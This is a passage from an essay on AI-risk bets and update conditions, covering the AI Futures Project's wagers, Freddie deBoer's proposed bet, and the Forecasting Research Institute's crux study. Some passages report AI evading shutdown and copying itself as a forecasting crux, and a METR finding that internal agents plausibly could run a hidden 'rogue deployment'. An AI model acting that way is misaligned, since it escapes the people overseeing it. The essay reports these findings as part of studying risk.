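A year without the predicted harm is strong evidence against a warning if nobody adopted safeguards, but almost no evidence if people did. If a researcher credits some minor precaution for every such year, though, nothing could count against her warning. She would need to name the safeguards beforehand and say how much difference she expected them to make.

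The two sides could also bet on cases where nobody has acted. If some companies adopt a safeguard and others don't, the researcher can predict more accidents at those that don't. This comparison has the same weakness as the pause example, because careful companies may differ in many other ways, but it still provides some test of her advice.

### The AI Futures Project's search for bets

After publishing its scenario, the AI Futures Project invited sceptics to challenge it. It received many offers and initially confirmed two bets.

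Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the project's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. The software entrepreneur Guillermo Rauch will judge the bet.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that the new scenario would be less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older forecast by Kokotajlo. A panel will compare them as of April 2028. Its members will come from a list that includes Zvi, Tetlock and the three best AI systems at the time. Under the announced terms, the project gets $800 if the new scenario is as accurate as the old one, and Kulveit gets $100 if it isn't.

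On those terms the project breaks even if its new scenario has a 100/900, or 11%, chance of matching the old one. But in the announcement the project also complains that 8:1 odds are "criminal" and that it is practically giving Kulveit money. The writer may have thought the chance was below 11%, perhaps because the older forecast had been unusually accurate. Or the announcement may have the stakes reversed, in which case the project would need to be 89% sure to break even. Since 11% and 89% suggest opposite beliefs, the bet isn't good evidence of the project's confidence until someone checks the stakes.

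The project was still looking for bets but complained that most offers depended on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI's abilities as AI improves itself. Ten $100 bets on closely related signs of an explosion amount to roughly one $1,000 bet on the explosion. They reveal little about who understands the details, since one event decides nearly all of them.

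It therefore asked for conditional bets on what would happen if there were an explosion. Its critics had already raised some suitable disputes. Max Harms, who mostly liked the scenario, thought companies would release their most advanced models rather than keep them for internal use. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought China had a better chance of catching up with the United States than the project believed. Either dispute could become a bet that is called off if no explosion happens.

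But conditional bets suit people who already think an explosion is fairly likely. A sceptic who puts it at 2% expects a 98% chance of getting his money back. Such bets could help people who share the project's basic view settle smaller disagreements, but they can't settle whether that view is right. That still requires bets on the repetitive question, even if the project's members find them boring.

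Another of its forecasts shows how hard it can be to check a condition. The project predicted that even after companies had developed AI capable of advanced hacking, only 4% of people would name AI as the most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. Gallup publishes its results, so the outcome is easy to check. But the project expected a muted reaction partly because the most frightening abilities would stay secret, and if they did, outsiders might not know that the condition had been met.

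The project probably no longer accepts bets. It isn't known to have announced this, but in February 2026 someone who had bet with it wrote as though it had stopped. That person had bet that US economic growth would not average more than 20% a year over any five-year period. The limit was about one and a half times the record set during the Second World War, so this was another bet about whether there would be an intelligence explosion.

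### DeBoer's seventeen conditions

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI would not seriously disrupt the economy within three years. DeBoer explained in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* that he would rather people stopped making predictions and showed what AI can do now. He offered the bet anyway because he thought it was the only way left to get anyone to take scepticism seriously.

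His claim was not conditional, but it had a similar problem, because many separate things must be true for him to win. The full terms appear in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*. There are 17 of them, and he loses if even one is false on 14 February 2029. They include:

- unemployment of no more than 18%;
- total US output between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026;
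- growth in output per hour of no more than 8% in any year and 20% over the three years;
- a fall of no more than 60% in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies;
- no occupational category losing half its jobs.

If the conditions were independent and each had a 97% chance of holding, deBoer would win with probability

0.97¹⁷ ≈ 60%.

To be 90% sure of winning, he would need each condition to be about 99.4% likely.

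In reality the conditions are closely related, because a severe depression could break several at once. That helps deBoer, since he loses in fewer scenarios when failures overlap. With 17 conditions that each have a 97% chance of holding, his chance of winning could range from 49%, if no two ever failed together, to 97%, if they always all failed together.

Traders on Manifold gave him a 60% chance overall, and they also traded each condition separately. The five lowest prices in Manifold's list were:

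| Condition | Chance of holding |
|---|---:|
| Total output stays in range | 86% |
| Employment in five professions, including software and law, falls by no more than 45% | 85% |
| The richest 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Output per hour stays within the limits | 78% |
| No occupational category loses half its jobs | 71% |

Multiplying just these five gives 34%, far below the 60% that traders gave all 17 together. Either the traders expected several conditions to fail together, or some of the prices were wrong. Both are plausible, since the traders use play money.

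The condition about occupations is probably deBoer's biggest mistake. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics divides jobs into 23 major groups and hundreds of narrower occupations, and one trader asked which of these he meant. Suppose each category has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing half its jobs in three years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will is about 2% for 23 major groups, but about 55% for 800 narrow occupations. A trader suggested interpreters and translators as an occupation likely to lose that many. On LessWrong, zeshen objected to this condition for the same reason but sided with deBoer on the others.

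Most of the other limits strongly favor deBoer. The economy could grow by 10% a year for three years, an extremely high rate for a rich country, without exceeding the limit on total output. That growth would probably push output per hour past its own limit, though, unless people also worked about 11% more hours. One trader refused to bet because deBoer could win despite enormous changes to the economy, or lose because a single occupation had collapsed while everything else stayed normal.

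He may have chosen such wide limits because his terms don't exclude disasters that have nothing to do with AI. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), he based his 18% unemployment limit partly on a figure of 15% during the 2008 financial crisis. US unemployment actually peaked at 10% after that crisis and came close to 15% only in April 2020, during the pandemic. A called-off bet would have let him set much tighter limits, such as 10% unemployment, with both sides taking their money back after a pandemic or a major war.

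### Three years or ten

There is no known published reply to the offer in Alexander's own words. TBPN Digest, in an account based on an interview with deBoer, reports that Alexander balked at three years and proposed ten instead. DeBoer saw this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. He was particularly annoyed by the prediction, which the account attributes to Dario Amodei, that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years.

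The complaint is much weaker against Alexander than against someone who had made that prediction. Alexander helped write the AI Futures Project's scenario, but he points to a remark from that time in which he gave events only about a 20% chance of moving as fast as it described. His forecasts of June 2026 allow a long delay between the arrival of AGI and its widespread use. He gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance that AI would take less than three years after AGI to do half of knowledge-work jobs. If these are independent, the chance of both is

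0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 6%.

Even then, AI might not be doing half of those jobs until the end of 2030, almost two years after deBoer's deadline. In the future Alexander considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, and AI has automated more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s.

So the two men seem to have agreed that 2029 would probably look fairly normal. A ten-year bet would have tested their real disagreement much better, though even that would have ended in early 2036, before the most dramatic changes Alexander expects. He wrote these forecasts four months after deBoer's offer, so they can't prove why he turned down a three-year bet. But they suggest that his reported counteroffer was a reasonable attempt to bet on what he believed.

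He might still have won the three-year bet because of the condition about occupations. Accepting it for that reason would have made financial sense, but readers would have learned very little about his view of AI.

### Caplan as judge of his own bet

Karnofsky expected AI to change the world economy dramatically but didn't know whether the change would be wonderful or terrible. Under his bet with Caplan, he wins if either extreme happens, so they never have to agree on why the economy went one way or the other. A conditional bet with separate terms for good and bad management of AI would have required them to define both.

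Under the terms Caplan published, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times or at most half its 2024 level. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The inflation-adjusted stakes imply a probability of about 17% for Karnofsky's side. Output would have to grow by about 7.2% a year for 20 years to quadruple, while steady growth of 3% would not double it.

Caplan will decide who wins. He doesn't have to follow official statistics, and he has promised to count production they might miss, such as machines that AI systems build in space for their own purposes. Karnofsky only needs to convince him that the required change is "plausible", a fairly low standard. If either man dies before the bet is settled, nobody pays, but a backup judge will still name a winner, and Tabarrok is first on the list of backups.

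Letting Caplan judge the result of his bet with Karnofsky seems sensible, because cheating over $6,000 in stakes would damage his long public betting record. The same arrangement would be reckless between strangers. DeBoer took nearly the opposite approach, relying on official statistics to prevent arguments about the meaning of words such as "AGI", but traders were soon arguing about what he meant by "category".

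Karnofsky's terms have drawbacks too. Nobody could tell from a win whether he had been right to fear AI or to hope for great things from it. He would also have trouble collecting after the worst outcomes, and his death would cancel the stakes. But if the economy quadruples, the two sides can settle the bet without deciding whether companies adopted enough safeguards, whether a two-week pause counted or whether people had heeded the right warning.

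## Why few researchers say in advance what would change their minds

Few AI researchers seem to publish update conditions, meaning statements of what would change their minds. Nobody has counted, but it is much easier to find a named researcher's probability of doom than an observation by a given date that would halve it. Publishing an update condition requires no opponent, stake or payout. So if the main obstacles to betting were gambling law, employers' trading rules, caution about money or the trouble of collecting after a catastrophe, researchers who refuse bets should be happy to publish update conditions instead. Fear for their reputations, professional custom or the difficulty of writing a condition that commits its author to anything could still explain why few do.

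### Observation, date and size

"I'd worry more if AI did something really dangerous" is not a usable condition. A usable one needs an observation that other people can check, a deadline, and the new belief that would follow. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give an example with an imaginary forecaster called Alice. She sees a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. She would raise this to 28% if AI showed by 2030 that it could copy itself and avoid being shut down, which she thinks is 35% likely. Those three numbers also fix what she must believe if it doesn't happen:

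(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 ≈ 15.7%.

People usually leave out a probability like Alice's 35%, but it matters. If she had thought the behaviour only 5% likely, its absence would have moved her from 20% to just 19.6%. A researcher can therefore name an event she doesn't expect and look open-minded with almost no risk of having to change her mind. It is worth asking her what she would conclude if the event hadn't happened by the deadline.

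Sceptics can't consistently name conditions that would change their minds a lot and are also likely to be met. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already the whole 0.1%. In general, the chance that a belief will grow k-fold is at most 1/k. A sceptic's conditions for becoming alarmed must therefore either be unlikely to be met or change her estimate only slightly, so she can look stubborn even if she reasons perfectly.

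### The same evidence, two starting points

Two people can agree on a condition, honour it and end up further apart. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1% and a worried researcher at 25%, and they agree on how strong each piece of evidence is. Bayes' rule gives:

| Evidence | Sceptic | Worried researcher | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None yet | 0.1% | 25% | 25 points |
| One observation, ten times likelier if catastrophe is coming | 1% | 77% | 76 points |
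| Three such observations, independent of one another | 50% | 99.7% | 50 points |
| One observation, ten times likelier if catastrophe is not coming | 0.01% | 3.2% | 3 points |

After one alarming observation, the worried researcher thinks catastrophe is probable, while the sceptic is still 99% sure it won't happen, and neither has broken a promise. It would take about three such observations to bring the sceptic to even odds. A single reassuring observation would do far more to bring their views together, because the worried researcher's estimate can drop much further.

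In practice they would probably disagree about the strength of the evidence too, as Marcus and Yudkowsky did over the Riemann proof.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The most serious attempt to record what would change people's minds about AI was an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree design together. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned group.

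The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs for video calls, about 35 of which had a moderator. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week.

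Eight weeks of argument hardly changed their minds. The median sceptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's went from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of those six gave the way governments and the public were responding to AI as their reason. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, a large change that came more from the news than from the argument.

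Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The sceptics stressed that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger rests mostly on theory. The concerned group stressed that progress is fast, that nobody knows how to make a powerful AI reliably pursue human goals, and that competition makes companies careless.

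Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions. They spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these and about an hour each on four. For every question, participants gave the chance of a yes and their probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers then calculated the probability if the answer was no, as in Alice's case. The table gives the group medians for six of the questions, all with deadlines around 2030:

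| Event | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no | Concerned: chance | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
| Computing needed for top performance in a major field falls 100-fold within a month | 2% | 0.3% / 0.1% | 15% | 32% / 23% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32% |
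| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 19% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 25% |

Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person. In the first row, for example, the concerned group's median hardly moves because its members disagreed. Some thought the finding would mean danger was close, while others would be reassured that the testers had caught it in time.

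### About 5% of the gap

The question in the first row, about dangerous abilities, was the best at bringing the two sides together. It names METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for such abilities, but a finding by a similar group would also count. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer to this question would have narrowed their disagreement more than learning the answer to any other question due by 2030.

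Rosenberg and colleagues work through one typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If testers found the abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so they would be about 30.3 points apart. If the deadline passed without such a finding, Blake would stay near 0.2% and Yael would drop to 19.4%, leaving them 19.2 points apart. Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance of the finding, so the average gap afterwards would be

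0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, slightly less than the figure their published inputs give. With either figure, the best question they found would remove only about 5% of the disagreement, and that is because Yael would become less worried if nothing happened. A finding of dangerous abilities would push the two further apart, as the earlier table shows.

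Several topics that dominate public argument about AI turned out to have almost no bearing on estimates of catastrophe. The median member of each group would not have changed their estimate at all if economic growth had reached 4% a year, or if AI had written academic reviews and popular apps on its own. A person could therefore badly lose a public bet on exams, mathematics or growth and have no reason to revise her estimate.

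The median concerned participant thought it 43% likely that economic growth would exceed 15% in some year by 2070, while the median sceptic thought it 2% likely. This was the most informative question for the concerned group, but on average the answer would have widened the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic in their views of the danger. A researcher who wins a bet on explosive growth may therefore persuade her opponent about the economy without bringing their views of the danger any closer.

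Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Their estimates of the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly similar, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the animals that died out when humans arrived. No event before 2030 is likely to settle which comparison is better.

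### Waiting for colleagues to move first

For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would have lowered its estimate from 25% to 6% if three of five safety researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) halved theirs, but the sceptics would not have changed their estimate in that case. They would have raised it from 0.1% to 1% if the typical superforecaster became much more worried.

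This can be sensible, because if careful people whom a researcher trusts have all changed their minds, she can infer that they saw something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is more likely, though they can't rule out simple deference to the group. But the method fails if everyone relies on it. If each of the five safety researchers were waiting for three of the others, none would ever change their mind. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, so they were partly waiting for one another.

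A researcher whose views depend on what her colleagues think has a reason not to say in advance what would change her mind. "I will change my mind when my colleagues do" sounds weak, even if it is the most accurate answer she could give.

The study's participants wrote dozens of conditions that would change their minds, once someone had paid for their time, drafted the questions and hidden their names. Any of those three could have made the difference, and the organisers chose people who communicate well. But the participants plainly had beliefs precise enough to write down. Because the study uses aliases, no outsider can check in 2030 whether Yael, for example, has become less worried.

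By mid-2026 the best crux was looking less remote. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. This isn't a yes to the question, which requires testers to conclude that AI can gather resources and avoid deactivation outside the company. It should still have made a yes seem more likely. If the median sceptic went from a 1% to a 50% chance of a yes and kept the other numbers in the table, the estimate of catastrophe would already be

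0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 0.55%.

That is more than five times higher than before, and still tiny by the concerned group's standards.

### The 2022 tournament, scored

The study followed the institute's 2022 tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts failed to persuade one another about extinction. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that the superforecasters who answered a later survey had put the chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100 at 0.225%, but raised it to 1% on the assumption that AGI would arrive by 2070. The experts raised their estimate from 2% to 6%.

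No one could yet score answers to the tournament's long-range questions, so forecasters instead earned credit for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. But superforecasters had an advantage because they predicted one another well, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

Real scores are now available for 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

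| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score on the MATH test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on the MMLU general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on the QuALITY reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by much more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But one surprise about language models explains most of them, so the true ratio is far smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were equally accurate across all subjects. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology.

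The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the early questions and their estimates of long-range risk, which gives little support for trusting whichever side did better on those questions. The 38 questions covered much besides AI, though, so a superforecaster who badly misjudged AI may still have reason to revise her estimate of AI risk. The institute has also left open how far anyone should revise a forecast for 2100 if one side proves right about 2030. Participants would do well to write down their own answers before 2030.

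Some researchers did learn from earlier forecasting errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated progress. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated it.

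### Almost right

Political experts have done worse at changing their minds, even when they had said beforehand what the evidence would mean. Philip Tetlock asked them how likely various events were if their own view was correct, and how likely if a rival view was. He used the answers to work out how much each expert should change their mind once the result was known. He called these advance commitments reputational bets.

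*Expert Political Judgment* reports how far experts changed their minds when events surprised them. Tetlock divided the experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. Foxes moved about 59% as far as their own earlier answers required and hedgehogs about 19%, and some experts moved the wrong way. Suppose an expert was 80% sure of her theory, then saw an event she had said was four times as likely under the rival theory. She should have dropped to 50%, but at those rates a fox would have stopped at about 62% and a hedgehog at about 74%.

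Experts whose forecasts failed had reasons ready, and the investment research firm CXO Advisory lists three in its summary of Tetlock's book: the forecast was wrong only on timing, it very nearly came true, or bad luck spoiled it. Others argued that they had made the right mistake, since it was better to be safe than sorry. *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, a post on Caplan's blog, gives an example from the end of the Soviet Union. Many specialists had expected the country to survive, and they could point out that the coup against Gorbachev might have saved communism.

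That may be true, and experts are entitled to mention it, since accidents do change history. But those who had been right very rarely admitted that they had almost been wrong. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found the same bias in how experts judged the past. They rejected stories of near misses that threatened their theories and welcomed ones that protected them. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the hedgehogs still did worse after Tetlock adjusted his scores to allow for several of these defences.

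The experts had many wrong predictions to explain away. Those who said they were at least 80% certain were right 45% of the time, according to the post on Caplan's blog. Tetlock gave a milder figure in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, saying that events experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

"Wrong only on timing" will be a popular excuse in AI, and often a fair one. McLau's forecast of a Millennium Prize proof missed by less than a year. A researcher who uses the excuse can keep believing her theory, but she should be less confident in it. Suppose she is 80% sure of a theory that gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years, while the rival theory gives 5%. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, her odds should be multiplied by 0.50 / 0.95, which takes her from 80% to about 68%.

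### Blaming a side assumption

People can also honestly disagree about what a failed prediction shows to be wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out early in the twentieth century that nobody tests a theory alone. A prediction follows from the theory together with other assumptions, for example about the instruments or what else is present. If the prediction fails, at least one of these must be wrong, but we can't tell which by logic alone. The philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the argument to knowledge in general.

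Astronomers have made this choice both well and badly. When Uranus departed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. He later blamed another unseen planet for a similar discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but that planet didn't exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity explained the orbit instead.

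Probability can say how to share out the blame. Suppose a researcher is 80% sure of her theory and 60% sure of a side assumption, and the predicted event will happen only if both are true. If they are independent and the event doesn't happen, her confidence in the theory should fall to

(0.8 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 62%.

If she had been 95% sure of the side assumption, her confidence in the theory should fall to about 17%. The same failure can therefore lower confidence in the theory slightly or drastically, depending on how sure the researcher was of the side assumption beforehand, which almost nobody writes down. Afterward, researchers may be tempted to remember that they always doubted the assumption.

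Saying in advance what would change your mind is harder than writing a bet, because a bettor can agree to lose on a technicality and still keep her opinion. A researcher who says what would change her mind has to decide which technicalities should leave her opinion unchanged, and if she is careful, she may think of so many that she gives up.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project exposed itself to more checking than most by including dated predictions in its 2025 scenario and later publicly grading them against events. Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up its developers' work, was one of the hardest things to grade. In a reply to readers, the project conceded that its figure for early 2025 had been too high. Its estimate for late 2025 was roughly what it had first believed about the start of that year, so on this measure progress was more than half a year behind its original estimate.

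The project blamed a side assumption. When it wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its study finding that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. The project therefore started its forecast from too high a point, and it suggested that this "arguably" made the grading unfairly harsh. This is a version of "almost right", but a respectable one, because the project named the mistake, said which direction it went and admitted that it still couldn't measure uplift well.

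Its members also changed their forecasts. The forecasting company FutureSearch tracked when three of the scenario's authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, expected a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best company's engineers do, much faster and more cheaply. All three pushed their dates later during 2025, towards FutureSearch's more cautious forecast. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again. People merely defending a position wouldn't have changed their forecasts in both directions.

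AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) made the dates slightly earlier still and promised regular revisions. That promise doesn't specify what would move the forecast or how far, so it isn't an update condition. The project's published model comes closer to being one. Its original version used METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, so a new measurement implied a new date. But the project can also change the model after seeing the evidence, as it did for this update. Improving a model is reasonable, but readers can tell how much of a change came from new evidence and how much from the new method only if the project also publishes what the old model would have predicted.

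### Conditions written by other people

Observers sometimes specify what should change someone else's mind. On Manifold, people can bet on whether Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*. The condition is met if AI systems come to earn a larger share of world output than human workers and some people are still alive within the following two years. If everyone dies, all trades are cancelled. To count as admitting he was wrong, Yudkowsky would have to say publicly and unambiguously that his prediction of doom was mistaken.

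In April 2025, traders gave him a 34% chance of admitting error, and that December they gave him 46%. Only 22 people had traded by then, using play money, so the change means little.

The question is also unfair to Yudkowsky, who predicts that everyone will die soon after someone builds an AI smarter than humans without a breakthrough in safety. The market counts any AI with at least the general ability of GPT-3, a model from 2020, as advanced enough. Its condition could therefore be met in a world where AIs were obedient but no smarter than humans, or in one where researchers had made the breakthrough. Neither would contradict his prediction, so he would be right not to recant. He never accepted the market's terms, and his own 2021 list of observations that would favour Christiano had no deadlines.

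Conditions that named people set for changing their own minds are hard to find. AI met Christiano's 2022 condition, an Olympiad gold medal, in 2025, but he isn't known to have published a new probability of transformative AI. Three years of other news would have changed his starting probability anyway, so a condition with a distant deadline needs revising along the way. Among the more sceptical, Barnett came closest to acting on a condition when he used the milestones from his lost bet to revise his forecasts. The condition that Marcus shares with Brundage, eight successes out of ten, is still untested.

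### A pledge to pause

Companies have made conditional promises too, but about their actions rather than their beliefs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped the pledge in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

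Like an update condition, the pledge tied a response to an observation. But Anthropic could have lost customers, staff and its place among the leading companies by keeping it, whereas a researcher who revises a probability loses mainly some pride. Dropping the pledge also doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed. Anthropic's managers could think a model as dangerous as before and conclude that a pause would only let someone less careful take the lead. It would therefore be unfair to treat the withdrawal as evidence that researchers won't change their minds when they said they would.

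Anthropic's change to its policy is good evidence that a conditional promise is weak when the party that made it can rewrite it. Anthropic needed no rival's permission, whereas Brundage can't drop any of the ten tasks without Marcus's consent. The lack of a promise is also an unreliable guide to behaviour, since Anthropic paused training in August 2026, six months after it gave up the pledge.
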